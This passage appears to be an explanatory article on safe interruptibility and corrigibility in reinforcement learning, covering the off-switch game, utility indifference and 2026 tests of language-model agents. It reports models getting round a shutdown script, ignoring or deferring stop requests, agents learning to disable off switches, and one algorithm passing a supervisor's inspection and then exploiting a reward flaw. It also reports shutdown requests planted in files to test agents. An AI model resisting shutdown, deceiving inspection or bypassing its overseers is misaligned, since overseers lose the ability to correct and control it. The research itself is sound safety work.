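# Safe interruptibility and human intervention in reinforcement learning agents

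## Why might a trained agent resist or seek being stopped?

A learning agent is safely interruptible if people can stop or override it many times during training and it still learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong named and formally defined this property in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. It belongs to the wider subject of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist attempts to correct it, change it or shut it down. Researchers study this subject because ordinary training can teach an agent to avoid or seek its off switch when its designers intended neither.

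### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring high total reward. At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is in some state (such as in the hall with the battery half full), takes an action (clean here, or drive to the kitchen) and receives a reward, a number that its designers assign to results they want. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy until the total reward is as high as the agent can get it.

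Later rewards usually count for less. Designers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 that is one step away is worth 2.7 now. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the cleaner got into the hall doesn't affect what happens next.

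The quantity that many agents learn is the Q-value, the expected total discounted reward of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose the cleaner's battery will last two more steps. Cleaning the hall gives a reward of 1 now and 1 on the next step, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Driving to the dirtier kitchen gives nothing now and 3 on the next step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the cleaner should drive. The cleaner starts training with arbitrary estimates of these Q-values and corrects them using the rewards it receives. In simple cases, it keeps the estimates in a table with one entry per state-action pair.

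The table doesn't record why the agent missed a reward. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the consequence with a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so its owners set the reward at 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the trip earns nothing. A job outside is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay in.

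In the paper's diagram, an outside job takes two steps: going out for no reward, then carrying the box for a reward of 1. Read literally, the diagram gives an average reward of 0.5 per step even in dry weather, so the simplified version here counts each trip as a single job.

The owners chose sensible rewards, and the person was right to rescue the robot from the rain. The bias arises because the robot counts the rescue as part of the task, whereas Orseau and Armstrong propose treating human intervention as external to it. They warn that simply deleting the interrupted trips from the training data doesn't solve the problem, since that is likely to introduce another bias. The robot doesn't need any notion of survival to learn to avoid interruption. If it could disable the shutdown button, and trips with the button disabled earned the full reward of 1, it would learn to disable the button by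 the same arithmetic.

### From one robot to agents in general

The warehouse robot learns only after people have stopped it many times, but an agent that can predict the results of its actions might resist the first attempt. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess once it is turned off, so it will rate any action that lets this happen as very bad and act to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to other goals, since almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that is still running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument on a slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A year earlier, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he had explained that a robot whose sole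 directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. The robot's wish to survive comes from its task and is neither innate nor programmed in.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. An agent may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respecting what people prefer. The argument that an agent will resist being stopped therefore needs a premise about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Russell's robot satisfies that premise because it was given only one directive, but a trained system may not.

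By the same reasoning, an agent that does worse by continuing than by stopping has a reason to get itself stopped. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids certain death if all rewards are non-negative and seeks it if all are negative. They define death as receiving no further observations, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but not here, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values change. Subtracting 1 from each of the warehouse rewards makes an hour of sorting worth −0.4, so a robot with nothing to do but sort would do better switched off.

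In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose deliberately giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that if it found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The standard objection is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks.

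### What a corrigible agent would have to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a corrigible agent should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

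They then narrowed this to a small formal problem with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The task is to find one that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
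4. It builds other agents only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

A natural first approach is to score the agent on its normal task until the shutdown button is pressed and on how well it shuts down afterwards, but the two scores have to balance. Soares and colleagues prove that if the score for shutting down is too low, the agent will sacrifice some reward to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will sacrifice some reward to get the button pressed.

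The early remedy, which Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference entry, traces to a technical report by Armstrong, is to compensate the agent so that it neither gains nor loses by being stopped. Soares and colleagues add a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility if someone does)

If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. It will then not give up any of its normal utility to change the probability of a button press. This seems to deal with both conditions 2 and 3.

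The correction does not satisfy every condition. For example, suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines halt on a shutdown command takes a little extra work. The agent will not do that work, because the correction compensates it for whatever it would lose in the shutdown case, so condition 4 fails.

In the other failure, the agent arranges its own shutdown. If its normal utility is 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, it expects 5 from merely watching the coin. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads, so the expected normal utility given no press rises to 10. The correction credits the pressed case with 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It acts as though arranging to be switched off after bad news could prevent the bad news, and condition 3 fails.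 Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this, but they saw no easy fix for the neglected machinery and left the problem open.

### Do current models stop when told?

All this concerns idealised agents. The agents now in wide use are language models that issue commands to a computer until a task is done. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven of them stop on request. They cut recordings of agents at work at ten different points, inserted one of six kinds of shutdown request, and looked at what the model did next. The recordings came from 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), 50 in Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and 50 sessions in SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents), which made 63,000 tests across the seven models.

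The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production outage that needed the resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. A model could stop, defer, refuse, or first ask to have the request's digital signature checked. Deferring, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

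Non-compliance was rare. It was highest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6%, compared with 1.4% for the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% for the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 accounted for most of it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that it was valid.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller trial of the two benchmarks with no means of verification, collecting 300 replies per model on each. Separately, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The right response to these requests is to ignore them.

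| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, signature check available | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check | Stops on planted requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

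The last two columns need to be read together. Fable 5 kept working through nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. An agent that cannot tell its operator's requests from text in a spreadsheet will either ignore some real requests or obey some forged ones, so some of what the test scores as resistance may be ordinary caution about forged instructions. It is hard to tell how much, because in 77% of the non-compliant replies without verification, the model continued the task without registering a refusal.

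In the main tests, the most common reason models gave for not complying on Terminal-Bench 2 was suspicion of the request, which appeared in 38.6% of non-compliant replies. Most of those replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check available to it. Models gave priority to the task in 22.0% of non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench 2 and 25.8% on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench Verified, about half the non-compliant replies gave no reason, and 14.4% said the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 took one budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles Russell's coffee robot, though the reason a model states may not be the real one.

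Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that, under their design, an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would score as fully compliant.

In an experiment published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues put the shutdown mechanism within the agent's reach. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

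The wording of the prompt strongly affects whether a model complies with shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a report on a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs once the prompt gave shutdown priority over the maths. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it. The researchers attributed the models' earlier behaviour to ambiguity about which of two orders took priority. A reader commented on the report that a model might still reason that staying on is useful but let an explicit order outweigh that, so the order would hide the reasoning without removing it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

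These tests measure behaviour but do not show that reinforcement learning caused it, since none of them compares the same model before and after such training. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models workplace tasks with an official route and a usually forbidden shortcut, such as disabling the controls about to end a computing job. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The researchers are explicit that they use their label for this behaviour to identify the kind of action, without attributing a cause.

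The nearest thing to evidence about training comes from questionnaires, which show only what models say when asked. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly.

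Papers from 2016 and 2017 addressed three separate questions about stopping an agent. Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without the interruptions changing what they learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), asked when an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch working. William Saunders and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), asked whether an agent can get through training without a catastrophe if a person, and later a program trained to imitate that person, blocks its dangerous actions.

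## Which learning algorithms ignore interruptions?

In the warehouse example, the interruptions became part of the task that the robot learned. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by defining interruptions differently. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, without changing the task, the rewards or the observations. The training data therefore look as if the agent had picked those actions itself.

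They write the resulting policy as a mixture:

INT^θ(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π is the base policy, which the agent follows when left alone, and π_INT is the interruption policy. I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation. It might be 1 when an authorised operator presses the button, or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff. θ, also from 0 to 1, is the probability that the agent follows π_INT when I = 1. If θ = 0.9, for example, the agent then follows π_INT nine times in ten and π otherwise. Both I and θ are part of the agent's design, and neither measures how often people press the button.

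θ has to start below 1 because the agent needs to explore. If every visit to some spot ended in an interruption, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not find out what they are worth. θ has to rise towards 1 because people want a button that works. One schedule that meets both demands makes the agent act at random with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and sets θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. If there are m actions, the chance of freely trying any particular one is then at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

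The drawback is that the button sometimes fails. With c′ = 1, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit to a state and a one-in-a-hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

Their definition of safe interruptibility compares the value of the agent's base policy with that of the best possible policy, starting from each situation the interrupted agent reaches and assuming no further interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes the gap between these values shrink to zero. Reward lost during past interruptions does not count. A policy that is already optimal passes trivially, so designers could train an agent undisturbed and add the button afterwards. The definition is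 harder to meet when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### One term in the update rule

Orseau and Armstrong show how an agent can fail with a task that has two states and γ = 0.5. In state s₁, action b pays 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a pays 1 and takes it to s₂. In s₂, action a again pays 1, but people may interrupt the agent there, and an interruption forces it to take b, which pays 0. Three values matter:

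- Taking a forever without interruptions is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- Taking a when half the visits to s₂ end in an interruption is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The last 0.5 is the value of all later rewards if no more interruptions come, so the true figure is lower.
- Staying in s₁ and taking b forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8.

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore learns to avoid interruption by staying in s₁. Its policy remains 0.2 below the best uninterrupted one however long it trains, so it fails the definition.

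Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for filling in a table of Q-values. After each step, both move the entry for the executed action part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward a target. The algorithms differ only in this target, which combines the reward r just received with the value of some action a′ in the next state s′. Suppose the agent has gone from s₁ to s₂ and someone interrupts it there. Its table already holds the correct values for the uninterrupted task, which in s₂ are 2 for action a and 1 for action b.

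| Algorithm | Target | Which action is a′? | Target for taking a in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest entry | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent actually executes next | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the base policy π | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Q-learning uses the highest entry for s₂, whatever the agent does there. The forced action's own entry is accurately low, but this doesn't lower the value of going to s₂. Sarsa uses the forced action's entry when the agent is interrupted, so with interruptions half the time its target averages 1.75. Lower estimates then reduce one another, and the value of a keeps falling until it is below the value of b.

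Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of a policy other than the one the agent is following. Sarsa is on-policy, so during interrupted training it evaluates a policy that includes the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action a′ in its update from the base policy instead of using the action the agent actually took. The drawn action is occasionally a random exploratory one, but exploration fades with time, and in the limit Safe Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

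These proofs assume that the task has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. These demanding conditions exclude tasks with irreversible mistakes, although preventing such mistakes is one of the main reasons for having a button. A robot that drives off the cliff, for example, cannot return to the top and try again. The conditions are much easier to meet in a simulator.

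### An agent with no reason to keep its button

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, adapted from one devised by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. The agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first that fits its experience so far, and acts optimally for it, except that it sometimes explores at random. They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its average shortfall goes to zero rather than its shortfall at each step.

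They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Yudkowsky (2017), in the wiki entry *Interruptibility*, replies that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It would not help with an agent that, like Omohundro's chess robot, foresees being switched off. If such an agent knew about the code that makes it interruptible, it would also have no reason to want that code to remain.

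The theorem shows that an agent can learn very well without resisting interruption. But the idealised agent ignores interruptions because it plans as though its policy will always be in control, and because its designers have placed the interruption mechanism outside the world it plans about. If the button were an object in that world, the agent would not go out of its way to break it, but would do so if the shortest route to its goal ran over it. The agent also would not prepare for a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown by finishing a delicate job first. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

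*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This would keep the mechanisms working, but an agent could still learn to avoid places where people use them.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on larger learning systems that use neural networks instead of tables. Its off-switch environment is a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal, and one cell of the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting it, which holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer walk.

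The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, so an interrupted agent finishes at about −100, while the detour to the button loses only a few points. Pressing the button therefore earns the most reward. The researchers wanted the agent to walk straight through the corridor anyway, so they measured safety with a separate score, based on the reward in uninterrupted episodes, and hid it from the agent.

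The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. The researchers trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it stored after an interruption. When the agent proposed going left in the interruption cell, the mechanism made it go up instead, which got it nowhere. If Rainbow stored "left", it would learn that going left from that cell fails, and the corridor would look like a bad route. If it stored "up", it would learn only that going up is useless there, which is true. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the executed action rather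 than the proposed one. Interruptions can therefore still affect what an off-policy algorithm learns if the software logs the wrong action.

### What the algorithm is trying to solve

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argue against dividing algorithms into off-policy ones that ignore interruptions and on-policy ones that don't, although the gridworld results seem to support this rule. They define a modified-action MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This covers Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, as well as safety filters, damaged motors, and supervisors who inspect the policy before letting the agent act.

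In an ordinary MDP, several ways of stating the learning problem have the same solution. When actions can be modified, the solutions differ, and an agent's behavior depends on which problem its algorithm solves. Q-learning looks for values that are consistent with taking the best action at every later step, and the equation for these values doesn't include P_A. It therefore finds the best policy for the unmodified task, as does Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications to later actions but ignores any modification to the current one. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that collect the most reward, account for modifications to both.

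Their case against the older rule depends partly on terminology. They call Virtual Sarsa on-policy because it draws a′ from the agent's current policy. But the agent does not follow that policy during an interruption, so Virtual Sarsa is then learning off-policy by the definition above. Under that definition, the older rule still predicts which of the four algorithms disable the off switch, but it does not predict the important difference between Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies.

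Langlois and Everitt ran all four on three tasks. Two were slightly altered versions of tasks by Leike and colleagues, the off-switch environment and one in which a bottle of whisky stands on the way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. In the third task, which Langlois and Everitt designed themselves, the agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it for real, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in either case. If it chooses the real job, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the job if the policy exploits the flaw there.

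| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real job, tries to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborts it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real job |

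The first two columns show opposite results. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it values each state as if its chosen actions would be carried out, and a sober agent could walk straight from the whisky to the gold. An agent that ignores interruptions for this reason will also ignore damage to itself. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action to log in each case. If they log the action that the drunk agent proposed, its stumbling becomes part of how the world works, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This only works when the modification depends solely on the proposed action and the current state. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is also less consistent than the table suggests, since individual training runs switched back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

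The last column is relevant to Orseau and Armstrong's initial assumption that the designers have specified the reward correctly. If they haven't, a safely interruptible agent goes back to the wrong behaviour after every interruption. Q-learning did so here, although it lost 3 points with each abort and would have earned 2 by doing the intended task. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. Evolution strategies collected the most reward by passing the inspection and then exploiting the flaw.

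Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can then learn to tailgate, which stops Adam from braking. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that observe everyone's actions can avoid this bias with a rule such as Q-learning, but agents that see only their own actions cannot unless a signal tells them when someone has been interrupted, so that they can discard those steps. Deleting data can itself introduce bias, but they show that it does not here, because whether an interruption occurs does not depend on the outcome of the step.

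### Policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether all algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and gave policy search as an example. Policy search adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Its most widely used branch, policy-gradient training, makes an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected, and less likely when it is followed by less. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, names two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, as the main reinforcement learning algorithms for training the language models behind these agents. The 2016 theorems therefore leave out a case that is important in practice.

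In the two-state task, interrupting the agent in s₂ reduces the reward that follows the move there, so a plain policy-gradient method should drift towards staying in s₁, as Sarsa does. A2C, which is of this type, learned to press the button. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a choice between three options paying 1, 0 and −1, with a mechanism that favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Q-learning put all its weight on the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to make the best option unlikely so that the mechanism would favour it, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the top two options and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the mechanism nor adapted to it usefully. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

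A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of whether policy-gradient training with interruptions teaches an agent to avoid or seek them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda et al., 2026) comes closest. It trained simulated drones with PPO while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering for 5 to 20 steps. The interrupted steps were left out of the policy update, so the drone got no credit or blame for the supervisor's actions.

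This is not a policy-gradient version of Safe Sarsa, because the part of the system that predicts future reward still learned from what happened during the overrides. A move that tended to lead to an override that reduced reward could therefore still be rated as bad. The experiment could not reveal any such effect, because the training overrides began at random times and no route avoided them.

Conrad and colleagues studied how drones behave when they regain control after an override. The drones cannot see all the traffic at once, so they have a memory, which an override fills with the results of someone else's steering. In 15% of matched pairs of flights, the interrupted drone crashed after regaining control while the uninterrupted one did not. Giving the network a signal that an override had occurred, and a separate pathway for processing it, cut this to between 4% and 6%. Orseau and Armstrong's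 proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent always sees the full current state.

Research on language models uses the word "interruptible" in other senses. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately models answer when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the problem partway through. Performance fell by up to 60% when the change came late. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents can adapt when a user revises a request.

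What a language model would learn from interrupted runs probably depends on how its developers score them. GRPO compares several responses to the same query. If one scores zero because an operator halted it, the update will make the steps leading up to the halt less likely, including any that were harmless or that made it easier for the operator to step in.

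## When does an agent gain by leaving its off switch alone?

Orseau and Armstrong's agents tolerate interruptions because they learn nothing from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe a robot that treats a press of its off switch as evidence that it was about to do something bad, which can give it a reason to keep the switch working.

They study a game with one robot, one human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is still to get the human as much utility as it can. It moves first and has three options:

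- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options:

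Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who makes no mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring yields 6 on average. Δ is therefore 4, the average loss the human prevents.

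Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. If the human is rational, allowing the action when U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below 0. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is at least 0, and this information has value because it might change the decision. Free information cannot hurt an agent that uses it well. Even a robot that is 99% sure of a good result gains a little by letting the human decide, since in the example Δ would be 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

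The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring could at best match the better of the other options.

The robot must also be uncertain about U to gain by leaving the switch alone. If it is certain that U = 10, then Δ = 10·π(10) − 10, which is zero if the human is sure to allow the action and negative otherwise. If it is certain that U = −10, then Δ = −10·π(−10), which is again zero or negative. (The paper's Equation 4 swaps the formulas for these two cases.) So a robot that is certain of U is at best indifferent, and even a 1% chance of human error makes it bypass the human.

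### How many mistakes can the human make?

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring in the example yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Acting at once yields 2, so deferring is better only if e is below 40%. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 90%, acting yields 8 and deferring yields 9 − 10e, so the threshold falls to 10%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer only if the human errs less often than the robot would by following its own best guess.

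People are more likely to get a close call wrong than an obvious one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a more error-prone human. With β = 2, the human allows an action worth 2 about 73% of the time and an action worth 10 more than 99% of the time. Their Theorem 2 covers any such pattern of errors, provided the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

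Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

The slope π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Δ is the robot's gain from deferring, which is proportional to its own uncertainty and the human's sensitivity to what is good, minus what it would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. With a faultless human and μ = 1, Δ is about 0.08 when σ = 1 and about 0.76 when σ = 3.

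Making a robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want has no basis for choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer whose robot receives a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. When the robot was programmed to trust the estimate less than it should, it had more incentive to defer but produced less value. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

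Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal distribution and show that five numbers determine the robot's choice whatever its beliefs: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. The two kinds of human error need to be separated because deferring to a human who allows everything gives the robot the same payoff as acting at once, while a human who stops good actions deprives it of their gains. In the example with probability 0.9, if the human catches every bad action but also stops more than one good action in nine, the robot gains more by acting without asking.

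Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that first learns the human's preferences from comparisons the human sends it, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred to the human, while robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that do not represent their own uncertainty. They also prove that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will never defer, even to a human who makes no mistakes. However, their model counts any failure to defer as disabling the switch, which would include a robot doing a job without asking for approval.

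### What if the robot knows something the human doesn't?

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, a robot may do better by bypassing even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0.

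| Operating system | Result of running older code | Result of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code it has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Part of the benefit is that the human can now tell which code the assistant has by whether it asks.

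Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Giving the human more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send slightly more information can also reduce how often it defers.

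The assistant here is serving the human well, but to a supervisor, a badly designed assistant that bypassed them would look much the same.

### What if the robot has finished learning?

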